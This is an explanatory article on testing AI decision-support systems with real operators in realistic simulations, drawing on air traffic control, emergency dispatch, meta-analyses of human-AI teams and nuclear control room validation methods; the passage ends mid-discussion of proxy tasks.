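# Testing AI decision-support systems with real operators in realistic simulations before deployment

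## What human-in-the-loop testing is and why model accuracy is not enough

A decision-support system is software that gives information, predictions or recommendations to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use these systems to suggest drug doses, air traffic control centres use them to warn of aircraft on converging paths, and military staffs use them to compare courses of action. The nurse, controller or officer who works with the system is its operator. In a human-in-the-loop test, operators make decisions with the system, usually in a simulated version of their workplace, while evaluators measure how well the operators and software perform together. The method is much older than modern AI. *Human-in-the-Loop Evaluations* (Silva-Martinez, Vos and colleagues, 2022) traces NASA's version back to the Second World War and to the test pilots who tried out displays, controls, seats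 and cockpit layouts.

### Inside a test session

Over five days in March 2025, four air traffic controllers tested CODA, an experimental digital assistant, in a simulator at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. CODA predicts when a controller will become overloaded and proposes handing some flights to AI. CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) describes the simulator setup. The controller sits at a working position with a radar display that labels each aircraft with its callsign, heading, altitude and speed. A pseudo-pilot at another position plays the pilots and responds to the controller's instructions by voice. A server runs the traffic and logs aircraft movements and controller inputs. The controller wears an EEG headset, which measures electrical activity in the brain, and a skin conductance sensor.

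CODA's interface shows the traffic, the controller's current and predicted workload and mental state, and the reason for each proposal. A yellow circle marks each flight under the AI's control. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes three scenarios: traffic that builds up gradually, traffic that thins out after a busy period, and two sharp peaks with a lull between them. Questionnaires covered trust and situational awareness. Conflicts between aircraft fell during peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes partly to the controllers' unfamiliarity with the system and partly to the added task of monitoring the AI's flights. With only four controllers, these results are no more than suggestive, but testing the software alone could not have produced them.

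In one of its two modes, CODA goes beyond decision support by taking over flights without asking, and the controller can only take them back. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes an AI that only gives advice. In the study, 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden watched a radar screen on which two aircraft converged and the AI advised a new heading for one of them. A controller could accept the heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. The Swedish site also had a reject button. The simulator logged the response time and the separation achieved, then paused while the controller rated the advice. Controllers responded more favourably when the advice aimed for a separation close to the margin they themselves preferred, so they can respond quite differently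 to equally safe advice.

### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

In writing about AI design, "human in the loop" usually describes a safeguard in daily operation, in which a person supervises the AI and approves or overrides its output. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase this way and describes how the safeguard failed in the Iraq war. The Patriot missile system misidentified allied jets as enemy aircraft, its operators approved the recommended attack, and American and British pilots died. In testing, the phrase describes a participant in an experiment. A human-in-the-loop test is a way to find out before release whether human supervision of the AI protects anybody.

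The Patriot operators' mistake was over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. The tendency to do this is also called "automation bias". Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. Salehi and colleagues note that people who have caught an AI in an error are prone to under-reliance, especially experts. Both mistakes lower joint performance, the quality of the decisions that operator and AI reach together. Asking operators whether they trust the system is a poor substitute for measuring joint performance. Salehi and colleagues had 177 subject-matter experts use simulated systems for checking identities and summarising documents. The experts gave better ratings to versions with richer information features, and ratings closely tracked trust, but high ratings did not necessarily come with higher joint performance.

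### The sequence of evidence

A human-in-the-loop simulation is one of several kinds of test, and a careful developer will want most of them. Tests that are closer to real use generally cost more.

| Stage | What happens | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone test | The model processes stored cases; nobody uses its output | Accuracy over thousands of cases | Little money and no risk, but no knowledge of users |
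| Human-in-the-loop simulation | Operators work through scenarios with the system | How operators treat right and wrong advice, including in emergencies too rare or dangerous to wait for | Simulator time and scarce experts, hence small samples |
| Silent trial | The model runs on live cases; its output goes into a log and stays hidden from operators | Accuracy and reliability on current data and real equipment | Connection to live systems, with nothing learned about decisions |
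| Controlled live trial | Some real cases get the advice and comparable ones do not | The effect on real decisions and outcomes | Months of work, many cases, and real people exposed to the system's errors |
| Monitoring in use | Staff track the system after release | Slow changes, workarounds, rare failures | Continuing expense, and harm may come before detection |

A silent trial can also run before the simulation and provide examples of the model's real mistakes to use in it. Simulations vary in realism. Many medical experiments give doctors a written case and AI advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a more realistic physical simulation, which let the researchers track clinicians' eye movements and observe how they interacted with each other and with the AI.

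Chen, Schnabel and colleagues made a similar comparison in *HINT* (2022) for everyday software such as email. Offline tests yield plenty of data but little detail. Laboratory studies yield detailed data, but they are expensive and involve few people. Live comparisons between versions also yield plenty of data, but users suffer the consequences of every failure. They also point out that a user sees only a small sample of a model's outputs, one after another, and may give up after a few bad ones, however good the model is on average across the whole test set.

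In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) compare most current evaluation to a clinical trial and call for something closer to epidemiology, which could show whether staff come to over-rely on a tool and lose their skills. They are promoting their own testing forum, but the gap they describe is real, because a simulation lasting a few hours cannot show how years of use will affect an operator.

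### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

A little arithmetic shows what the standalone test leaves out. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI's advice is right. Let *a* be the share of those cases in which the operator's final decision is also right, and *b* the share of the remaining cases in which the operator gets it right in spite of bad advice. Joint accuracy is then

*J* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

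A standalone test measures *p* but not *a* or *b*. Suppose the advice is right 90% of the time, and operators end up right in 95% of those cases and in 40% of the others. Joint accuracy is 89.5%. Suppose a new version is right 92% of the time, but operators have grown so used to good advice that they correct only 10% of its errors. If they still end up right in 95% of the cases where the advice is right, joint accuracy drops to 88.2%, even though the model has improved.

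A model's accuracy alone is not enough to predict how well people will perform with it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface and pool of participants for different tasks on which the AI was equally accurate (73%). In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

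A model can also help people who are more accurate than it is, so a buyer who compares only their separate scores could wrongly dismiss it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Alone, the people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Llama raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

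Operators learn over time where a system tends to fail. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which an updated, more accurate version disrupted the collaboration because it made new, unexpected errors. A developer may therefore do better to release a less accurate update whose mistakes operators already know how to catch.

### The Copenhagen dispatcher trial

When a person's heart stops outside hospital, survival can depend on whether the emergency dispatcher recognises the cardiac arrest from what the caller says and talks the caller through resuscitation. Copenhagen's emergency medical service had a machine-learning model that recognised cardiac arrests well in recorded calls. It flagged 84.1% of the real arrests (its sensitivity) and correctly left 97.3% of the other calls unflagged (its specificity). *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*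 (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports what happened when dispatchers received the model's alerts.

The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. Every second during a call, the model estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far. When the estimate passed a threshold, the computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In the intervention group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, which the dispatcher could heed or ignore. In the control group, the system logged the alert but did not show it. The trial randomised 5,242 calls. After the researchers removed false alarms and some other categories, such as repeated calls about the same incident, 654 confirmed cardiac arrests remained.

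Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%), a difference that was not statistically significant (*P* = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers began resuscitation instructions in 64.8% of the calls with the alert and 61.9% of those without, which was also not a significant difference. The model alone still performed well, with a sensitivity of 85.0% across all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. If the intervention group had followed every alert, they would have recognised another 22 arrests and reached recognition about 20 seconds sooner.

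The better detector did not make dispatchers better, partly because the model and the dispatchers were largely catching the same cases. On calls that set off an alert, dispatchers without any help already recognised about nine in ten arrests. The alert could add at most 9.5 percentage points, yet the researchers had planned their sample around a difference of 10. The published counts give a rough 95% confidence interval for the gain of about −2 to +7 points, which excludes the benefit the researchers hoped for but is compatible with a modest one.

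The other part is how the dispatchers responded. About four in five alerts were false, which gave dispatchers a fair reason to discount them, though the trial did not establish that this was why they did. Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts. They write that they should have trained the staff more, and they call for a model with fewer false alarms. They also concede that the same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so experience with the alerts may have improved their performance on the control calls and narrowed the difference.

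The suppressed alerts amount to a silent trial inside the live one, and they show the limits of that stage. The model was almost exactly as accurate on live calls as on recordings, but the servers were too small for the load, and about a quarter of all calls went unprocessed. A silent trial alone would have shown that the model was accurate and needed more hardware, but it could not have shown how little the alerts changed. A simulation with dispatchers might have shown this years sooner if it had reproduced the many false alarms.

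### What the pooled experiments show

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in decision support.

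The average combined two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. The Copenhagen model was more sensitive than the dispatchers, so it belongs to the second case.

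Newer AI does not seem to have closed the gap, although there was some earlier sign that it might. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23 alone. The follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. It reports a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a difference of −0.35 against the better of the two, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. The second figure needs more caution because only 171 of the results include a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each step.

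Riedl and Weidmann's participants did better with GPT-4o than GPT-4o did alone, probably because they could question the model and go back and forth with it. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to older data on one-way advice, from 1,621 people who saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. There, the gains came almost entirely from deferring to the AI where it was right. On every question it got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it. An alert on a dispatcher's screen or an advised heading on a radar display is also one-way advice.

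The pooled averages in both meta-analyses are a poor guide to any one product, because over 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The choice of comparison also matters. In many cases, operators using an AI do worse than the AI would alone, and a trial that compares them only with unaided operators will miss this. Where law or safety requires a human decision, however, the unaided operator is the relevant comparison, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge.

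### Tests that improve a design and tests that judge it

Developmental tests look for faults while there is still time to fix them, and a final validation test assesses whether the finished system, including the people who operate it, does its job acceptably. NASA makes a similar distinction between developmental and verification evaluations, which Silva-Martinez and colleagues describe. In early evaluations, one or several participants, who may be engineers, try part of a task in virtual reality or a mock-up of wood and foam core, mainly to provide comments. In a verification test, participants follow a script through realistic tasks in the most faithful replica available, mainly to provide performance data on response times, errors and workload. The test needs a minimum number of participants, typically five or ten, and reviewers check beforehand that the test plan matches the requirements.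 Nuclear control room validation is a similar, formal kind of test.

A single test does not work well for both improving a design and deciding whether to accept it. A team that revises its design after every session gradually fits it to those operators and scenarios, so a good score on the same material is weak evidence of how the system will perform with others. A final test needs a finished design, new material and an acceptance criterion, which is a level of performance that the team sets before anyone sees the data.

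A test's label does not show whether it is developmental or final. ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation school, announced a week of trials of an AI adviser for resolving aircraft conflicts as the "first validation session", then called the same week a dry run a few weeks later. CODA's four-controller exercise was titled "final validation", although the project was at technology readiness level 2, near the bottom of a nine-step scale. A rigorous method does not make a test final either. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* randomised cases and kept its assessors unaware of which had involved the AI, but the researchers still call it formative. They expected the copilot to make physicians more accurate and also to lead them to repeat its mistakes, a result mainly useful to a team that can still change the product. *Real-time validation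 of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (Gauci, Koopman and colleagues, 2026) is also developmental work by NASA's division. It reports lower workload and higher capacity with the system, along with participants' requests for better integration, better coordination and more realistic scenarios.

The practical reason to keep the two separate is timing. Silva-Martinez and colleagues recommend verifying on a high-fidelity mock-up before the flight model goes into production, because if a failure is discovered on the flight model, there may be no time left in the schedule to correct the design and test again.

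## How a simulator result can support a claim about real operation

Suppose ten control room crews handle every emergency in a simulator within the time limits. The developer wants to conclude that crews will do as well in the real plant, over decades, in events that nobody scripted. To do so, the developer must generalize first from the observed runs to all the runs that these and other crews might have had in the same simulator, and then from the simulator to the plant. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) gives the fullest account of what can justify both steps. They wrote it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose reviewers needed criteria for judging new control room designs. Integrated system validation is a performance test of the complete system, with equipment, software, procedures and crew working together.

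### Why the nuclear industry needed the method

During the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so they inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling system at the right pressure. A relief valve on the tank had stuck open and water was escaping, but steam forming in the reactor pushed more water into the tank, so the gauge read high while the core was short of water. One operator, following the emergency procedure, took the reading to mean that there was too much water. The operator later testified that "hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications".

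The gauge correctly showed the tank level, and the procedure dealt with the accidents that designers had foreseen, but together they misled a crew facing a different accident. Developers had traditionally "validated" such plants by showing that each component was reliable. O'Hara and colleagues argue that this cannot work, because a complex system's performance emerges from how its parts, including the people, interact. Testing an AI model on its own has the same limitation.

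*The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) traces the NRC's present approach to human factors back to principles introduced after the accident. By 1994 the agency had a model for reviewing human factors in reactor designs, but its validation criteria were general until the 1997 report added detail.

### What it means to validate a design

No test can prove that a design will always perform acceptably. O'Hara and colleagues treat a design the way the philosopher Karl Popper treated a theory, as something that can survive attempts to refute it but can't be proven. A design is validated when serious attempts to show that it is unacceptable fail, so passing an easy test does little to validate it.

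In validation, an evaluator lets everything that matters vary at once, rather than varying one or two things and holding the rest constant as most experiments do. The evaluator checks whether performance still meets the criteria and looks for a particular cause only when it does not.

Evaluators cannot check most predictions from simulator tests against reality, because comparable data from real plants exist only for a limited set of normal events. For emergencies, they have to argue that the simulator and the plant are alike in the respects that affect performance. O'Hara and colleagues divide this argument into four kinds of validity, adapted from earlier work on field experiments. A serious weakness in any one of them undermines the prediction.

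A hypothetical AI adviser can illustrate these weaknesses. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) discusses AI that could filter the many alarms in a disturbed plant or help operators diagnose the fault. The hypothetical adviser reads the alarms and names the most likely fault, and the crew decides what to do.

### System representation: is the test enough like the real thing?

The plant model and the interface, which stay the same from run to run, need high fidelity. Crews and events vary, and no test can include every operator or every accident, so crews and events also need good sampling. Evaluators should identify the characteristics likely to change performance, such as an operator's experience or whether a written procedure covers the event, and make sure the sample spans them.

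A simulator calculates the state of the plant exactly, so unless evaluators add drifting and broken sensors, the alarm adviser will receive better data and make fewer mistakes than it would in service.

The crews may also be unrepresentative. In *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, O'Hara and Wachtel warn against replacing operators with engineers or instructors, using only volunteers, picking crews known to be good, or including people from the design organisation. Operators who volunteer to try an AI adviser may be keener on it than the colleagues who will have to use it.

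The choice of events can be just as misleading. If every scenario is a textbook accident with a single fault, the test will cover only situations that the developers prepared the adviser for. O'Hara and Wachtel want some scenarios to include multiple failures, which they note happen frequently even though they go beyond the accidents that a plant's design assumes.

### Performance representation: do the measures capture what matters?

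A simulator test needs to measure more than whether the plant stayed safe. Operators' workload and understanding of the situation shape their actions, and their actions change the plant. Skilled crews can compensate for a poor design by working harder, so the plant may come through the test safely but with little margin. O'Hara and colleagues therefore call for measures at every level of this causal chain.

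Suppose the adviser names the wrong fault, and a crew follows its advice for several minutes before the supervisor notices a pressure reading that does not fit the diagnosis. The plant stays within its safe limits. An evaluator who looks only at the plant will count the run as a success and miss how close the crew came to failure. Counting how often crews accept the advice would be worse, because it would reward over-reliance whenever the adviser was wrong.

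Measurement can also change the behaviour under study. If an evaluator stops the scenario to ask the crew what they think the fault is, the question may prompt them to check the AI adviser's answer, and they won't have that prompt in a real emergency.

### Test design: could something else explain the result?

The way evaluators run the sessions can distort the results even when the simulator is faithful and the measures are good. O'Hara and colleagues give the example of telling crews to be careful because the procedures may be misleading at some point. The crews then respond to the warning as well as to the events. Telling crews that the adviser sometimes makes mistakes would have the same effect, and they might check its advice far more closely than they would on an ordinary night shift.

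The order of scenarios matters too, since a crew that sees the adviser make an early error may distrust it for the rest of the day. The pairing of crews with scenarios also matters. If the weakest crews get the easy scenarios and the strongest crews get the hard ones, every run may succeed even though the weaker crews could not have managed the hard ones. Random assignment solves this only when there are many crews. O'Hara and colleagues recommend giving each crew a similar range of scenarios and varying the order when there are few.

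Designers who test their own product may let their expectations influence the results, by giving crews unintended cues or judging them generously. The 1997 method therefore requires a team with some independence from the designers. Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, point out that independence has a practical limit, because the engineers who know a system intimately may also be the best people to write demanding scenarios for it. One compromise would be to let these engineers help with the scenarios while other people run and score the sessions.

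Some distortion will remain whatever the evaluators do. Operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and their decisions cost nobody any money. At the Davis-Besse plant in 1985, an operator did not start an emergency cooling method that the procedures called for, which would have released radioactive water into the containment building and shut the plant down for a long clean-up. A crew might accept an AI's advice to take such a step in a simulator but resist it in the plant, so the test would underestimate how often operators reject good advice.

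### Statistical conclusion: could the result be luck?

Performance varies between crews and between runs by the same crew, so evaluators need to consider whether repeating the test would give a different result. The average is a poor guide to this. O'Hara and colleagues are interested in whether any individual run falls outside the acceptable range.

Suppose crews have ten minutes to isolate a leak. Nine crews take six minutes each, and the tenth, misled by the adviser, takes twenty. The average is 7.4 minutes, well within the limit, even though one crew in ten failed.

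If one crew in ten would fail the test, a small sample may not include such a crew. Inconsistent instructions or unreliable ratings add noise that makes the results harder to interpret. A narrow margin is a reason for caution even when every crew passes. If most crews isolate the leak in nine and a half minutes, just under the time limit, a slightly harder event could push the next crew over it.

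### Why the burden of proof lies on the design

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, an assumption that is kept unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. In most research the null hypothesis is that two conditions do not differ, but for validation O'Hara and colleagues use the null hypothesis that performance is unacceptable.

Evaluators presume that a design is unacceptable until a test shows otherwise, because few crews and noisy measurements make any presumption harder to overturn. If evaluators presumed that the design was acceptable, a poor test would probably not overturn that presumption, and a developer could improve the chances of approval by testing badly. Presuming that the design is unacceptable gives the developer a reason to test well.

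The ten-minute limit can illustrate the difference. To keep the arithmetic simple, take the criterion to be the average time across all crews. The crews in the test average 8 minutes, with a standard error (the uncertainty in that average) of 1.5 minutes. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is then roughly

8 + 1.645 × 1.5 ≈ 10.5 minutes.

The true average could be over the limit, so the design has not passed. An evaluator who presumed the design acceptable would find no significant evidence of a breach in the same data and would approve it. If a larger or more careful test gave the same average with half the standard error, the upper end would fall to about 9.2 minutes, and the design would pass under either presumption. In practice, a small sample needs a larger multiplier than 1.645, and a criterion that every crew must meet needs a wider margin.

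This rule reduces the risk of approving a bad design but raises the risk of rejecting a good one. In the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), the proceedings of a 2015 workshop, John O'Hara reports an objection the psychologist Christopher Wickens raised in 1998. Wickens argued that when evaluators wrongly reject a system, its users lose something better that might even have made them safer. The objection is serious for AI in fields where people make many errors without it, because a hospital that rejects a helpful adviser leaves its patients exposed to mistakes the adviser would have prevented. It justifies running a larger test, or comparing the system with current practice instead of an ideal, but it doesn't justify presuming that an untested system is safe.

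Formal statistics will seldom settle whether a simulator result supports a claim about real operation. O'Hara and Wachtel acknowledge that covering many conditions leaves few runs under each one. Crews also reach acceptable results by different strategies, so a departure from the average is not necessarily a fault. Where there are too few runs for a statistical test, O'Hara and Wachtel accept a documented judgement that the margin is wide enough. Any doubt the evidence leaves should still count against the design.

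### Where acceptance criteria come from

O'Hara and colleagues describe four sources of acceptance criteria.

| Source | How evaluators set the level | Example for the alarm adviser | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering requirement | Analysis of the plant yields a limit | Crews isolate the leak within ten minutes, even when the advice is wrong | Many measures, such as workload, have no such limit |
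| Benchmark system | Crews face equivalent conditions on a system that is already acceptable | Workload is no higher than in the present control room | Someone must decide how large a difference matters |
| Norms | Many earlier evaluations used the same measure | Workload scores fall in the range typical of acceptable systems | A new kind of system may have no comparable history |
| Expert judgement | Specialists decide what is acceptable | Instructors judge the quality of the crew's diagnosis | Experts differ, for instance in their aversion to risk |

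A validation will need several kinds of benchmark, because a time limit and a workload rating are different kinds of quantity. Norms are attractive, but they take an industry years to build. Aerospace has norms for workload questionnaires such as NASA-TLX because designers have used the same scales in many evaluations. For an AI adviser, the natural benchmark is the same workplace without it, provided crews are tested in both under similar conditions.

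Boring and Lau complain that it is often unclear what level of performance is acceptable, and that researchers have put more effort into inventing measures than into working out what counts as a good score. Even with clear criteria, the results may conflict. Suppose crews with the alarm adviser meet every time limit but report a higher workload than they do now. No formula can decide whether that is acceptable. Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, told the NEA workshop that checking scores against criteria is only a first step. Skraaning compared the final decision to a court trial, where people weigh complex evidence through structured argument. Scott Malcolm of the reactor company Candu Energy stressed at the same workshop that the process must end in a clear verdict of acceptable or not acceptable. The two views are compatible, and together they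 mean that someone has to take responsibility for a judgement that the criteria alone do not determine.

### The limits of prediction

O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that a validation test can predict real performance only to a limited extent, because evaluators cannot eliminate every threat to validity. The plant that goes into service may differ from the one tested in its interface, staff or training, and it may not behave as the simulator's model predicted. An AI adviser widens this gap if its developer keeps updating the AI after the test. The test also does not usually cover organisational factors, such as safety culture and the approach to administrative procedures.

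O'Hara and colleagues say the final safety evaluation should rest on several kinds of evidence, each with its own sources of error, that point to the same conclusion. These include the qualifications of the design team, analyses of the operators' tasks, checks of the interface against guidelines, the validation test, trials in the finished plant and, eventually, successful operation. They compare this to defence in depth, which means protecting a reactor with several barriers so that no single failure is fatal. They also expect the measures within the validation test to agree. For example, fast responses are less reassuring if the crews misunderstood what was happening.

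Different kinds of evidence, such as a silent trial and a simulation, can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Agreement between two tests is much weaker evidence when they share a weakness. If the developer based both the standalone test and the simulator scenarios on the same list of known faults, good results in both would reveal little about faults not on the list.

### Validation in stages

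Boring and Lau mainly criticize integrated system validation for coming too late, like a test on NASA's flight model. The validation also has to support a conclusion about years of operation using only a few crews and a few of the practically unlimited scenarios. Boring and Lau want evaluation to begin early and continue throughout the design.

NEA's *Multi-Stage Validation of Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) defines this approach as a series of successive, coordinated validation activities. The French utility EDF was already working in a similar way. Cecilia De la Garza of EDF told the 2015 workshop that the company had run three preliminary campaigns for a new reactor between 2002 and 2008 and four final ones between 2009 and 2013, with another planned. Crews worked through simulations lasting three to four hours, then discussed them with the evaluators for two to three hours.

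EDF's reliability specialists also considered what a crew's habits might lead to in other situations, even if they did no harm in the scenario being simulated. For example, a crew using the alarm adviser might stop reading the original alarms. This does no harm while the advice is right, but the specialists would ask what happens when it is wrong. This reasoning provides more information from each expensive run, but it depends on the specialists' judgement.

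Early stages cannot replace the final test. De la Garza said that, in theory, later campaigns do not re-examine what an earlier one has validated. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that performance emerges from the whole system. An adviser that works well alone may fail once the crew must also deal with procedures, telephone calls and a second fault. O'Hara's review for the workshop lists how to combine results across stages as one of the unsolved problems. Despite their criticism, Boring and Lau see the final test as the culmination of the earlier work. They also propose treating steady improvement as evidence that a design succeeds, but a design can improve at every stage and still not be good enough.

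### Smaller tests for smaller changes

The full method suits a new plant or a large safety upgrade, but it is a heavy burden for a modest upgrade. Braarud, Svengren and colleagues (2019) tried a graded version, in which the effort depends on the change, on upgrades to turbine controls and control rooms at four Duke Energy nuclear units. They used targeted scenarios, expert observers, simple rating scales and interviews with the crews. The measures and the observers' findings agreed, and the company's managers considered the identified problems relevant. This is encouraging evidence that a lighter test finds real problems, but it does not show how many more a full validation would have found.

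A 2022 guide from the engineering association IEEE covers validating single components and subsystems as well as whole systems, with the goal of "reasonable confidence" that the requirements are met. Morrow and Hughes Green, who work for the NRC, report that its reviewers can now adjust the depth of a review to a design's novelty and importance for safety, while validation with operators remains central. By that standard, even a small piece of AI advisory software may deserve a thorough test, because it is new and can influence important decisions.

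### What AI changes

Bye, of the Halden project, argues that validation requirements should not depend on the technology inside the system. Bye says developers should first establish who will use the AI's output and for what, derive the requirements from that use, and test the people and the AI together in simulated conditions before the system goes into operation.

AI has most trouble meeting the standard of reliability. Bye notes that developers may be content with an AI that is right 94% of the time, whereas nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. A few dozen simulator runs cannot demonstrate a rate that low. Bye discusses a 2025 proposal by R. Winther to get round this by using an AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe. Conventional systems would run alongside it, and the safety claim would rest on them. For an AI that advises operators, this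 works only if they keep using the conventional systems. The original alarms offer little protection if the crew stops looking at them, and a human-in-the-loop test can show whether that happens.

The 1997 method also needs an adjustment for AI advisers that Bye's argument does not mention. O'Hara and colleagues treat the interface as a fixed part of the system, which evaluators need only copy accurately. But an AI adviser can be right in one situation and wrong in another that looks much the same to the crew. Bye adds that large language models can invent answers, while simpler machine-learning systems can, to some extent, be relied on to give the same output for the same input. Because the advice varies, evaluators have to sample it as they do crews and events, including cases in which it is wrong, as well as copy the adviser's screen.

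## Building the replica and choosing the operators

The AI's screen is the easiest part of a workplace to copy, because the developer already has the software and can run it on an ordinary monitor. It takes more effort to reproduce the process that the operator controls, the data that reach the AI, the pace of the work and the other people in the room. Each of these can affect whether an operator notices bad advice, and so can the choice of people who play the operators.

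### What the replica has to copy

A control-room experiment in Turin illustrates the work involved. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The operator watches diagrams of six plant sections, works valves by hand when automatic controls fail, and can shut the plant down in an emergency. The simulator has 80 alarms, including some nuisance alarms, and many can go off at once.

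The researchers divided 92 volunteers into four equal groups. The first group had paper procedures and alarms that all looked equally urgent. The second had the same paper procedures, but colours marked each alarm's priority. The third read the procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI that recommended actions. Everyone faced the same three faults, ranging from a failed pressure controller to a failed temperature controller combined with a broken cooling control. On average, the group with coloured alarms and paper procedures rated its procedural support slightly higher than the other groups did, including the one with the AI.

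Simulator builders commonly distinguish three kinds of fidelity. Physical fidelity is how closely the replica looks, sounds and feels like the workplace. Functional fidelity is how closely it behaves like the workplace. For example, opening a valve should lower the pressure at a realistic rate, and the alarms and the AI's advice should change to match. Psychological fidelity is how closely the demands on the operator's attention, memory and judgement match those of the real job, including the reasons to hurry or defer to others. A replica can be strong in one and weak in another. Operators can't discover their mistakes in a perfect copy of a control room if nothing happens after a wrong action. A plain computer screen with a realistic process, a deadline and a ringing telephone may come closer to the job than that copy would.

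The replica should show the AI's advice where operators will see it at work, amid the same clutter. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion. A test using a page with only the suggestion on it would probably have missed this problem. The replica should also include the other guidance that operators use, so that the test can reveal problems in using it alongside the AI. In Turin, the AI's advice overlapped with the on-screen procedures, and participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought that they conflicted and stopped using the AI.

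The simulated process has to respond to the operator's actions, because people often correct themselves after seeing the result of their first attempt. Some Turin participants who worked without alarm priorities followed the wrong procedure, saw that it did not solve the problem and went back to find the right one. A test with still pictures would have recorded only their mistake.

The replica should reproduce delays in the AI's data as well as faulty sensors. An AI dosing adviser may receive laboratory results instantly in a test but an hour late on the ward.

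A realistic pace includes quiet periods as well as busy ones. The Turin participants worked through three emergencies in about an hour, which is a reasonable way to study how people handle alarms but cannot show how quickly an operator would respond after six uneventful hours. Interruptions also matter because they take up attention that an operator needs to check the AI's advice.

Teams are the hardest part to reproduce. In the third Turin scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none of them did. Amazu and colleagues think the number of alarms overwhelmed the participants. The supervisor may also have had little authority over volunteers who had never worked on a shift together. A company that counts on a supervisor to stop operators from following bad advice would need to test real crews to find out whether this works.

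A replica can add problems of its own. One Turin participant who meant to close a diagram pressed the emergency shutdown button, which was the same blue as the close button. The researchers had also added a button for accepting the AI's suggestions, to track its use, but participants frequently forgot to press it. Such mistakes are findings about the product only if the finished version will have the same buttons. Otherwise they are side effects of the test, and a count of button presses would understate how often people followed the AI. Evaluators therefore need a list of the differences between the replica and the product, to check whenever a result surprises them.

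### When a cheap mock-up is enough

A cheap mock-up is enough if it copies every feature that affects the result. Paper sketches can show whether nurses understand the wording of an alert, but not whether they would read it on a busy ward. Physical fidelity is worth paying for when space, movement or sightlines matter, as in the intensive-care simulation that tracked clinicians' eye movements. *Enhancing the Validation of Human Factors in User Interface Software Testing* (Goetz, 2025) describes a trial of a cockpit app for planning quieter take-offs. Four of the 11 pilots said the size of its controls could make it difficult to use in a moving aircraft, a problem that is easy to overlook at a desk.

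Simplifying the task is riskier than simplifying the equipment. Researchers often replace a real decision with a proxy task, an easier substitute that they hope will give the same answer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does in two online experiments about the fat content of meals.

Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of food and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI explained its decisions either by showing four similar meals with known fat content or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people judged for themselves whether the fat content was above a given level. Most of them saw the AI's recommendation and explanation,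 which they could use or ignore.

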